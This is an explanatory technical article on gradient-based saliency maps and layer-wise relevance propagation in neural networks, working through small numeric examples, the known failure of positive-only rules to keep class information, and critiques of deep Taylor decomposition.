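# Gradient-based saliency methods with entangled and redundant features

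## What an input gradient measures

Gradient-based saliency methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. They score each input, such as a pixel in a photograph, by how fast the output changes when that input changes. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map, and users tend to read its bright areas as the parts of the picture that led to the prediction. These methods belong to the wider class of attribution methods, which assign each input an importance for a single prediction.

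Two properties of trained networks make attribution scores hard to interpret. One unit often helps encode several unrelated concepts (entanglement), and a network often has several pieces of evidence for an answer when any one would be enough (redundancy). Attribution methods react differently to these properties because they measure different things. An input gradient measures only the effect of a very small change to the input, which is one part of a feature's importance.

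### From input to logit

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums them, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In image classifiers that function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and changes negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases. They stay fixed afterwards, so the output depends only on the input.

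The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one output of a model with respect to every input, evaluated at a given example. For a classifier, that output is usually a logit, the number the last layer produces for each class before the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so its input gradient has 150,528 entries.

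The idea has two origins. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a predicted class probability, intended for any kind of classifier. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to deep image classifiers, using the gradient of the logit rather than the probability.

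The choice between probability and logit matters. If p is the probability of a class and s its logit, then for any input x

∂p/∂x = p × (∂s/∂x − m),

where m is the average of the derivatives of all the logits with respect to x, with the class probabilities as weights. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "dog" merely by lowering the logit of "cat". Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability for this reason when they generated images to maximise a class, and they found the results of their trials with it less prominent visually. The bracket also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a very confident prediction has an almost empty probability gradient even where the logit is still changing steeply.

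### One backward pass

A network with two inputs illustrates the computation. Let h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and f = 3h₁ + 4h₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. In the forward pass, the inputs to the two ReLUs are 1.5 and −1, their activations are 1.5 and 0, and the network's output is 4.5.

The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. The derivative of f is 3 with respect to h₁ and 4 with respect to h₂. A ReLU leaves a derivative unchanged if the unit's total was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, so the 3 stays and the 4 becomes 0. Multiplying the 3 by the weights of h₁ gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂, so the input gradient is (6, −3). Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies the same rule to four units with totals of 1, 0, −1 and −10. The incoming derivatives are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and only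 the 0.4 is kept. The largest, 1.1, becomes zero because its unit's total was exactly zero, where the ReLU has a kink and its derivative is set to zero by convention.

The same procedure works in a large network, where one backward pass computes the derivatives with respect to every pixel. Training also uses this procedure to update the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are computed all the way back to the input.

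A saliency map needs one number per pixel, but the gradient has a signed number for each of the red, green and blue channels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three magnitudes. A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 scores 0.05, and a pixel with 0.04 in every channel scores 0.04. This choice is a convention, and other conventions can rank pixels differently. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, summed scores over the channels. Summing magnitudes would reverse the order of the two example pixels, giving the first 0.08 and the second 0.12. Taking magnitudes also discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues then averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

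*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* tested the maps in an object localisation contest. Its system had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although it was trained without object positions. The maps evidently carry information about where an object is. However, the system first used a segmentation step to spread the bright pixels to neighbours of similar colour, because a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object. Locating an object also doesn't show which pixels the network relied on.

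### Sensitivity and contribution

Baehrens and colleagues had in mind a chemist who wants to modify a compound and needs to know which change would move the prediction, and in which direction. The gradient is the right quantity for this use. They trained a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which compounds cause mutations, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. The inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. The gradients were predominantly positive for nine of ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic, and negative for all five known to have the opposite effect. They also showed that epoxides raise the predicted risk in most compounds but hardly at all in steroids, an exception that agrees with earlier laboratory findings.

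Asking why a prediction came out as it did is different from asking how sensitive it is to each input. For example, the linear model f = 3a + b outputs 2.3 at a = 0.1 and b = 2. The derivatives are 3 for a and 1 for b, so the output is three times as sensitive to a. But a contributes only 0.3 of the output, while b contributes 2. Ranking the features by sensitivity therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

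Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. An investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so an extra dollar is better put in the second. But if the investor had placed $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final sum and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local and contribution scores global, and they hold that an explanation usually calls for global scores. That seems right for the question "why this output?", but it would be poor advice for the chemist.

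The products 3 × 0.1 and 1 × 2 are examples of gradient times input, an attribution method that multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model. In the small network above, it gives 6 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, which happen to add up to the output of 4.5. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4.5, not 6, because h₁ switches off when x₁ falls to 0.25 and the output stays constant below that. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares that add up to it, is another way to measure each input's contribution.

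Gradient times input uses zero as its baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of features. An input that equals zero therefore gets no attribution, however large its derivative. The meaning of zero depends on how the images are prepared for the network. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, so a zero pixel there is average rather than black. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method involves such choices, and they urge researchers to report them.

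### How far the gradient holds

A derivative describes a function near one point. Each ReLU in a network is either on, and passes along the total it receives, or off, and passes zero. For a ReLU network, "near" means within the region of inputs that share the same on/off pattern. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes each layer as a matrix multiplication and an added bias, followed by a mask of ones and zeros. Fixing the masks leaves only multiplications by constants and additions, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and the gradient is the same everywhere in the region. The region has flat sides, and crossing one switches at least one ReLU, which can change the gradient abruptly.

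The small network has four such regions. At x₂ = 0.5 the derivative for x₂ is −3, so raising x₂ lowers the output, from 4.5 to 1.5 at x₂ = 1.5. There h₂ switches on and the slope becomes +1. At x₂ = 2, h₁ switches off and the slope becomes +4. By x₂ = 3 the output is 6, higher than at the start, and the gradient is (−4, 4), with both signs reversed. The gradient at the starting point is correct for that region but doesn't show how the slope changes outside it.

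In two studies of digit classifiers, inputs typically lay very close to the boundary of their linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest boundary. Throughout training, the typical distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, or 0.0004 to 0.0015 for a network with a thousand neurons. In the digit classifier that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) studied in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, all 10,000 test images lay in different regions, and the median distance to a boundary was 0.0006. This is less than the change from moving a single pixel by one grey level, which is about 0.004 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

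So for these networks, an input gradient is exactly correct only over changes too small for a person to notice. It can still be useful over larger changes, since neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slopes. Lee and colleagues' count shows that the derivatives differed from one test image to the next, but not by how much. When they added a training penalty that pushes boundaries away from the data, the median distance rose to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%. Networks with smooth nonlinear functions, which include most transformers, have no exactly linear regions, so their gradients are strictly correct only at the point where they are computed.

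### Concepts, shared neurons and redundant evidence

People mostly want explanations in terms of concepts, such as "striped" or "written in French", rather than single inputs. To find a concept inside a network, researchers treat the activations of all the neurons in a layer as one point in an activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which the network encodes a concept. If making a picture more striped raises the activations of two neurons equally, the direction for "striped" is (1, 1). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adopts a definition in which the direction represents the concept and a coefficient gives its intensity. This definition is a working assumption, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

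Entanglement is overlap between the neurons or directions that encode different concepts. If "furry" has the direction (1, −1), it overlaps with "striped" because both concepts use both neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Features or components are redundant when several carry the same evidence, so that some can be removed without changing the output. For example, a classifier may be redundant in this way if it can recognise a fire engine by its ladder alone or by its colour alone.

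Two concepts can share neurons without having overlapping directions. If "furry" and "striped" have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons are polysemantic, but the directions are orthogonal, so a change in "striped" doesn't change the reading along "furry". When there are more concepts than neurons, the directions can't all be orthogonal, and a reading along one picks up some of another. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

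The literature sometimes conflates polysemanticity with superposition. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a neuron in the sixteenth block of a vision-language model that responds strongly to circles, squares, pink and red, and weakly to triangles and blue objects. The paper treats this neuron as strong evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions against that inference, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity. The neuron is good evidence that concepts share a unit, but it doesn't establish why they do.

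Entanglement, redundancy and correlation in the data are also easy to confuse. Entanglement is a property of the network's internal code, in which different concepts share neurons. "Striped" and "furry" can share two neurons even if stripes and fur never appear in the same picture and only one of them affects the logit. One can detect the sharing by recording activations on striped and furry inputs.

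Correlation between inputs is a property of the data, not the network. Photographs of cows tend to have green pixels in the lower half, but a network trained on them may still ignore the grass. If f(a, b) = a, the derivative with respect to b is zero however closely b follows a in the dataset. Correlation does complicate removing an input, because its replacement can be drawn from a reference distribution regardless of the remaining inputs, or from values that those inputs make likely. Sarpong and Commey note that these two procedures agree only when the inputs are independent.

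Whether either of two features would be enough on its own depends on the function the network computes. Let f = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. The output is 1, stays at 1 if either input drops to zero, and falls to 0 only if both do. Both derivatives are zero, which is called saturation. The features a and b need not be correlated or share a neuron for this to happen. Ablation, which means removing a feature and measuring the effect, must remove the two features together as well as separately to reveal that either is enough.

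One of these situations can also lead to another. If a and b are each either 0 or 1 and always agree in the training data, then f = a and f = min(1, a + b) give identical outputs on every training example, so the data cannot determine which function a network learns.

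## How relevance propagation divides a prediction

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for showing what single pixels contribute to a classifier's decision. The relevance of an input or hidden unit is the share of the output that LRP assigns to it. LRP is designed so that the relevances in every layer add up to the output being explained, a property called conservation.

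The calculation starts at the logit of one class. That unit's relevance is the value of the logit, and every other logit gets zero. LRP then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed to its total. If aᵢ is the activation of a lower unit i and wᵢⱼ is its weight to an upper unit j, the contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

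Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the total that unit j receives, including its bias.

The network from the previous section, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and f = 3h₁ + 4h₂, is small enough to work through by hand. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.7, the hidden units have activations of 0.3 and 0.2, and the output is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. So h₁ has a relevance of 0.9 and h₂ has a relevance of 0.8.

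The total of h₁ consists of 2 from x₁ and −1.7 from x₂. Its relevance is three times its total, so x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets −5.1. The total of h₂ consists of −1 from x₁, 1.7 from x₂ and −0.5 from the bias. Its relevance is four times its total, so x₁ gets −4, x₂ gets 6.8 and the bias gets −2. Altogether, x₁ has a relevance of 2, x₂ has 1.7 and the bias has −2, which add up to 1.7.

But the inputs alone add up to 3.7. Some versions of the rule avoid this by leaving the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs share all the relevance. The total of h₂ is then 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the final relevances become 4.86 for x₁ and −3.16 for x₂. They sum to 1.7 as intended, but x₂ now counts as evidence against the output instead of for it, even though the network is the same.

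Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a relevance map would be conservative even if it spread the output evenly over all pixels or gave all of it to the first pixel. How informative a map is depends on the rule for dividing the total.

### When relevance is gradient times input

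The relevances of 2 and 1.7 above are exactly gradient times input. The gradient at this input is (2, 1), and multiplying each component by its input gives (2, 1.7).

In every ReLU network, the basic rule with biases counted gives each input a relevance equal to its value times its derivative. To see why, let cⱼ be each unit's relevance divided by its activation. When a unit is on, its activation equals the total zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels from the basic rule and leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ. Dividing by aᵢ gives cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, summed over the units that are on, which is the chain rule for the gradient. Both calculations start from 1 at the chosen logit, so cᵢ is the logit's partial derivative with respect to aᵢ at every layer.

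For the equivalence to hold, Ancona and colleagues require only that all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, whereas Sarpong and Commey list it for networks without biases. The difference comes from how the basic rule accounts for biases. Without biases, the two versions of the rule coincide, and gradient times input adds up to the logit. Gupta and Arora (2019) give a short proof in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Multiplying the input of such a network by λ multiplies its output by λ, and differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x · ∇f = f. This equality fails with biases, as in the 3.7 example above. For a randomly selected image in VGG-19, an image classifier with biases, Gupta and Arora found a roughly linear relation between the logits and the sums of the pixel scores, but they had no theory to explain it.

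With nonlinear functions other than ReLU, relevance can differ from the input times the gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove that the relevance given by the basic rule (with a small stabilising term) equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its total, f(z)/z, replaces the derivative f′(z). For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For tanh, they can differ greatly. At z = 3, the derivative is about 0.01 because the function has almost flattened out, but the ratio is still 0.33. A tanh unit at this point therefore contributes very little to the gradient but keeps substantial relevance.

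The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio of its output to its input is very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus units, and suspected that such large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features.

In a ReLU classifier, the basic relevance propagation rule is itself a gradient method. The real differences come from the rules practitioners use instead, so a comparison between "gradients" and "relevance" means little unless the reader knows which rule and network were used.

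### The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules

The basic rule is unstable when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In the example, h₁ has a total of only 0.3, and its relevance of 0.9 turns into shares of 6 and −5.1. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

This shrinks the shares, most of all for units whose totals are close to zero, and some relevance disappears at each layer.

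The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing w⁺ for a weight with negative values set to zero, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule without biases. As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less and less, and in the limit only the positive ones remain. That limit is the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ.

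The alpha-beta rules, a related family, divide the positive and negative contributions separately, weight them by α and β respectively, where α − β = 1, and subtract the weighted negative part from the weighted positive part. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule.

For the example network, whose output is 1.7, the rules give these results:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, biases counted (gradient times input) | 2.00 | 1.70 | 3.70 |
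| Basic, biases left out | 4.86 | −3.16 | 1.70 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1, biases counted | 1.73 | 0.67 | 2.40 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| Z-plus | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The z-plus result looks the tidiest. It is conservative, it has no negative values and it contains no large numbers that cancel. However, setting x₁ to zero would raise the output from 1.7 to 4.8, and setting x₂ to zero would raise it to 6. Each input has a negative weight to the hidden unit that the other one activates, so each holds the output down as well as producing it. The z-plus rule drops the negative weights from the backward pass, and with them any sign of this conflict. (Gradient times input doesn't show it here either.)

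Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that requiring positive relevances amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. This assumption may be reasonable for a detector whose output is zero when the object is absent, but it is harder to accept for a classifier with many competing classes. Ancona and colleagues report that it did not hold in their tasks.

### Why positive-only maps lose the class

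Discarding negative contributions has a worse effect in deep networks, where the resulting maps become nearly independent of the class they are meant to explain (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019, *When Explanations Lie*).

Under the z-plus rule, each layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries. The final map is the product of these matrices and the starting vector. Only the starting vector depends directly on the chosen class.

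In an example network, every layer has two units and divides relevance in the same way. The first upper unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 30% to the second, while the second upper unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. One class starts with all its relevance in the first unit, and another starts with all of it in the second. One layer down, their relevances are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, they are (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444). The gap between the classes shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so after ten layers it is below 0.00001.

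The general proof is geometric. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same quadrant (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and span a cone there. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces non-negative weighted sums of those columns, which stay inside the cone. Sixt and colleagues prove that the cone shrinks towards a single direction as the number of layers grows, provided that the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The product then converges to a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector. People usually normalise saliency maps before looking at them, which removes this scaling too.

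Negative entries prevent this convergence. If each upper unit in the toy network gave 150% of its relevance to one lower unit and −50% to the other, the totals would still be conserved, but the gap between the two classes would double at each layer. Small differences would also grow, which agrees with what Sixt and colleagues found: alpha-beta rules with large enough α and β avoid the convergence but give rather noisy maps.

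Sixt and colleagues tested whether real networks are deep enough for the problem to matter, since the theorem concerns infinitely many layers. They replaced the relevances at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both down and computed the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small classifier with six layers. Only the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, did not come close to converging. For the other methods, the similarity generally reached at least 0.99. The median for z-plus in the six-layer network was within a millionth of 1, so convergence does not require a very deep network.

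Sixt and colleagues computed z-plus maps for VGG-16 on a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, and the maps for the two classes were practically identical. Across the test images, the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed. Explanations have no ground truth, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. Images in the usual datasets show one kind of object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it explains. And for some uses, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, local low-level features may be predictive enough.

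Guided backpropagation is another popular method with this weakness, but for a different reason. It computes a gradient, but at each ReLU it also sets the derivative arriving from the layer above to zero if it is negative. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than gradient maps, with sharp outlines of the object.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with random weights, guided backpropagation produces a rough copy of the input. Their network has one layer of convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of the image, followed by a layer that computes the logits. For each patch, the gradient is the sum of the filters that are on, each multiplied by its weight to the logit. On average, half of those weights are negative, so the sum is random noise. Guided backpropagation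 keeps only the filters with positive weights. Each filter that is on points at least partly in the direction of the patch, and with many filters their components in other directions cancel, so the sum approximates the patch. Together, the patches reproduce the image, regardless of which class is being explained. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

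The proof is for a random network, which has learned nothing to explain, and it doesn't directly apply to a trained one. But Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a picture of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the guided map hardly changed.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show the input information a network uses in its decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. This would explain why the maps can look meaningful and still barely change when the network's weights change. It also means that a bright pixel does not represent a contribution to a particular logit.

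### Attempts to bring the class back

Several groups noticed that the maps lacked information about the class, and proposed repairs, before Sixt and colleagues explained the problem. Contrastive LRP computes one z-plus map for the chosen logit and another for all the other logits together, normalises both and subtracts the second from the first. In the toy network this would leave 0.027 for one unit and −0.027 for the other after three layers. The subtraction makes the remaining difference visible, but the difference still shrinks with every layer. Contrastive excitation backpropagation instead uses negative weights only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the maps depend more on the class, but expect the problem to return if the network has more fully connected layers below that one.

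Gupta and Arora compute a map for every class and compare each pixel's scores across the maps. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. They chose this approach because, in a classifier's gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten 3, many of the same pixels had positive scores for several different digits.

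Competition suits gradient times input because its maps differ between classes. It would do little for maps that had fully converged. Under a conservative z-plus rule, those maps would all show the same pattern, scaled by each class's logit. The class with the highest logit would have the highest relevance at every pixel, so competition would leave its map unchanged.

The most common fix is to use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the fully connected classification layer of a network for tissue images, and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. This preserves negative contributions in the upper layers and produces smoother maps in the lower ones.

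Sixt and colleagues found that this kind of mixture helps only partly. In VGG-16 the maps change with the class, but mostly in how bright each region is. The relevances that leave the fully connected layers form a coarse grid over the image, and the converging rule used in the layers below produces nearly the same details for every class. In ResNet-50 the mixture didn't solve the problem even for whole regions. That network averages over all positions just before its last layer, so the backward pass sends the same vector to every position, and the convolutions below mix positions over much of the small 7 × 7 grid.

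A mixed-rule relevance map from a VGG-like network can help identify which region matters for a class, but it is much weaker evidence about which details within that region matter.

Arras and colleagues (2022) tested the z-plus rule on questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as what shape a certain object has, for which the correct location is known. The maps highlighted the object in question, so the rule seemed to work well there even on its own. They suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a similar network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 sets of maps. The maps changed when they asked a different question, but when they made a map for a wrong answer to the same question, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", it looked the same as before.

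The map changes with the question because this network combines a code for the question with the image features before its upper layers, and the two parts are trained together. Changing the question changes the activations, and the z-plus rule divides relevance according to activations. So the map can mark the right object without containing any information about why the network answered "sphere". Sixt and Landgraf add that if the last layers were retrained to give different answers, the map would not reflect the change.

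This matters for choosing a rule, because tests of location and tests of influence can favour different ones. Heydari, Said and colleagues (*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, 2026) ranked the feature maps inside two networks for aerial images of floods by their relevance, then deleted or inserted them in that order and recorded how the logit changed. The epsilon rule did better than the other LRP rules in this test, and gradient-based scores also did well. But they note that tests against object masks have generally favoured rules such as z-plus for image networks. The example of the spheres and cubes shows how a map can score well against masks and still fail to explain the answer. The deletion test more directly measures what a logit depends on.

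### The deep Taylor justification

Bach and colleagues designed their propagation rules to conserve relevance, and the choice among them depended largely on what worked. Montavon and colleagues set out to derive the rules from a principle they call deep Taylor decomposition. Many later papers cited it as the reason to trust LRP.

The principle is to treat each unit as a small function of the layer below and to ask what would have to change for its relevance to vanish. Take a hidden unit whose relevance equals its activation, with total w · x + b. Starting from the actual input x, move in some direction v until the total reaches zero. The place where this happens, x̃, is the root point. Along the way each input i changes by some amount, and wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) is what that change took away from the unit. These amounts add up to the unit's relevance R, and working them out gives

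Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (w · v) · R.

Each direction v produces a different rule. The z-plus rule comes from moving only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value. In the example network, h₂ has a positive weight only for x₂, so only x₂ moves. Lowering it from 1.7 to 1.5 switches h₂ off, and x₂ gets all of h₂'s relevance. The gamma rule comes from moving all the inputs in proportion to their values, with an extra factor of 1 + γ where the weight is positive. For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, Montavon and colleagues prove that the z-plus rule yields a conservative map with no negative values.

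One experiment tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits, using a network trained to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The deep Taylor maps placed most of the relevance on that digit. Squared gradients did too, but they also put a considerable amount on the empty border. The network had only one hidden layer, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a problem that builds up over many layers.

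Sixt and Landgraf raise two main objections. The first concerns how far the root point may be from the input. The calculation uses a first-order approximation, which is exact in a ReLU network only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input. Montavon and colleagues hoped to avoid the tiny regions of deep networks by working one layer at a time, but Sixt and Landgraf prove that this doesn't enlarge the region in which the root point must lie. They also computed the root points for 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers. None of the four rules they tried kept all its root points in the right region. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which all points in the same region share. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, although the root point is supposed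 to lack the evidence for the prediction.

The second objection is that the theory puts too few limits on the root points. If they stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the root point, which is gradient times input when that point is zero. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the calculation at every layer. The theory hardly restricts how they move, so one can choose them to produce any map.

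Both objections seem sound, so deep Taylor decomposition no longer serves as a guarantee, but they don't show that any particular rule is useless. The experiment used an untrained network, which is enough to refute a general claim but doesn't measure how large the errors are in practice. The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules are therefore heuristics, and one has to judge each by how its maps behave.

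### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two operations that the rules above don't cover. An attention layer computes weights from its input and uses them to average information from different positions. A normalisation layer divides all the activations at a position by a measure of their overall size. Both operations multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another, which breaks conservation even without biases.

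For a product y = ab, gradient times input gives both factors a score of ab, so the scores sum to twice what they should. With normalisation, the scores sum to zero, because scaling both activations by the same factor leaves the normalised values unchanged. For example, dividing the activations 3 and 4 by the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. For the 0.6, gradient times input gives the 3 a score of 0.384 and the 4 a score of −0.384.

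AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP to transformers, splits a product's relevance equally between the attention weights and the information they average. For normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant, so the relevance of each normalised activation goes back to the activation it came from. In the example, the 3 gets the whole 0.6.

The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores uᵢ into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1. Even if all the scores are zero, the weights are not, so part of each weight doesn't come from any score. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function at the current scores, which gives

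R(uᵢ) = uᵢ (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ)),

and leaves the rest of the relevance in the constant term, much as a bias absorbs relevance under the basic rule. In a transformer, then, relevance and gradient times input differ even if every linear layer uses the basic rule.

Splitting a product in half is a convention, and other extensions of LRP divide it differently. One of the flood networks that Heydari and colleagues studied has layers that multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a sigmoid computes from another branch of the network. Following an earlier rule for recurrent networks, they give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate only scales the signal, so the relevance of the product already reflects the gate's effect. This preserves the total relevance, but an input that acts only through the gate gets a relevance of zero, even if changing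 it would close the gate and remove the signal.

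## Whether shared neurons disturb gradients less than relevance

A neuron's relevance depends on its activation. If the neuron responds to both stripes and fur, fur in the picture can raise its relevance even when the logit depends only on stripes. A gradient leaves out the activation, so it may seem safer when concepts share neurons.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, come close to this argument. They ranked the channels of several vision networks by importance and switched them off in that order. (A channel is the set of neurons that apply one convolutional filter at different positions.) Gradients often did well for the first few channels because, they say, the gradient "faithfully measures the local sensitivity of the model to changes". This explanation is about small changes.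 Because they treat every channel as one concept, it doesn't address channels that encode two.

### Activation times response

A formula in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument precise. The method adds a step to a trained network that rotates one layer's activations onto new axes and back, which leaves the output unchanged. Each concept gets some of these axes, which form the columns of its matrix U. The concept's coordinates are Uᵀa, where a is the vector of activations.

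The rotation back rebuilds each activation aⱼ as a sum of contributions from the concepts. Under the basic relevance rule, a concept receives the same fraction of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ as it contributed to aⱼ. Adding this up over the neurons, and writing cⱼ for the ratio Rⱼ/aⱼ, gives the relevance of the concept:

R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc).

Chormai and colleagues interpret c as the model's response to a small change in the activations. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, cⱼ is the partial derivative for every active neuron (see the previous section). Chormai and colleagues also prove that gradient times input has this form. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input before multiplying.

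For a single neuron, the formula reduces to aⱼcⱼ, while the gradient contains only cⱼ. Another concept that uses the same neuron changes aⱼ and therefore the relevance. The argument that sharing disturbs gradients less works if the other concept doesn't change c. It also assumes a relevance rule for which c is the gradient, which isn't the case for the gamma and z-plus rules.

### Two concepts on two neurons

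Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes concept A as (1, 0) and concept B as (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap because both concepts activate neuron 1. The next layer computes the output with the weights (1, −0.75). For B, this gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output depends on A but not on B.

| Concepts in the picture | Activations | Output | Gradient | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
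| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (1, −0.75) | (0.6, −0.6) |
| A and B | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1.6, −0.6) |

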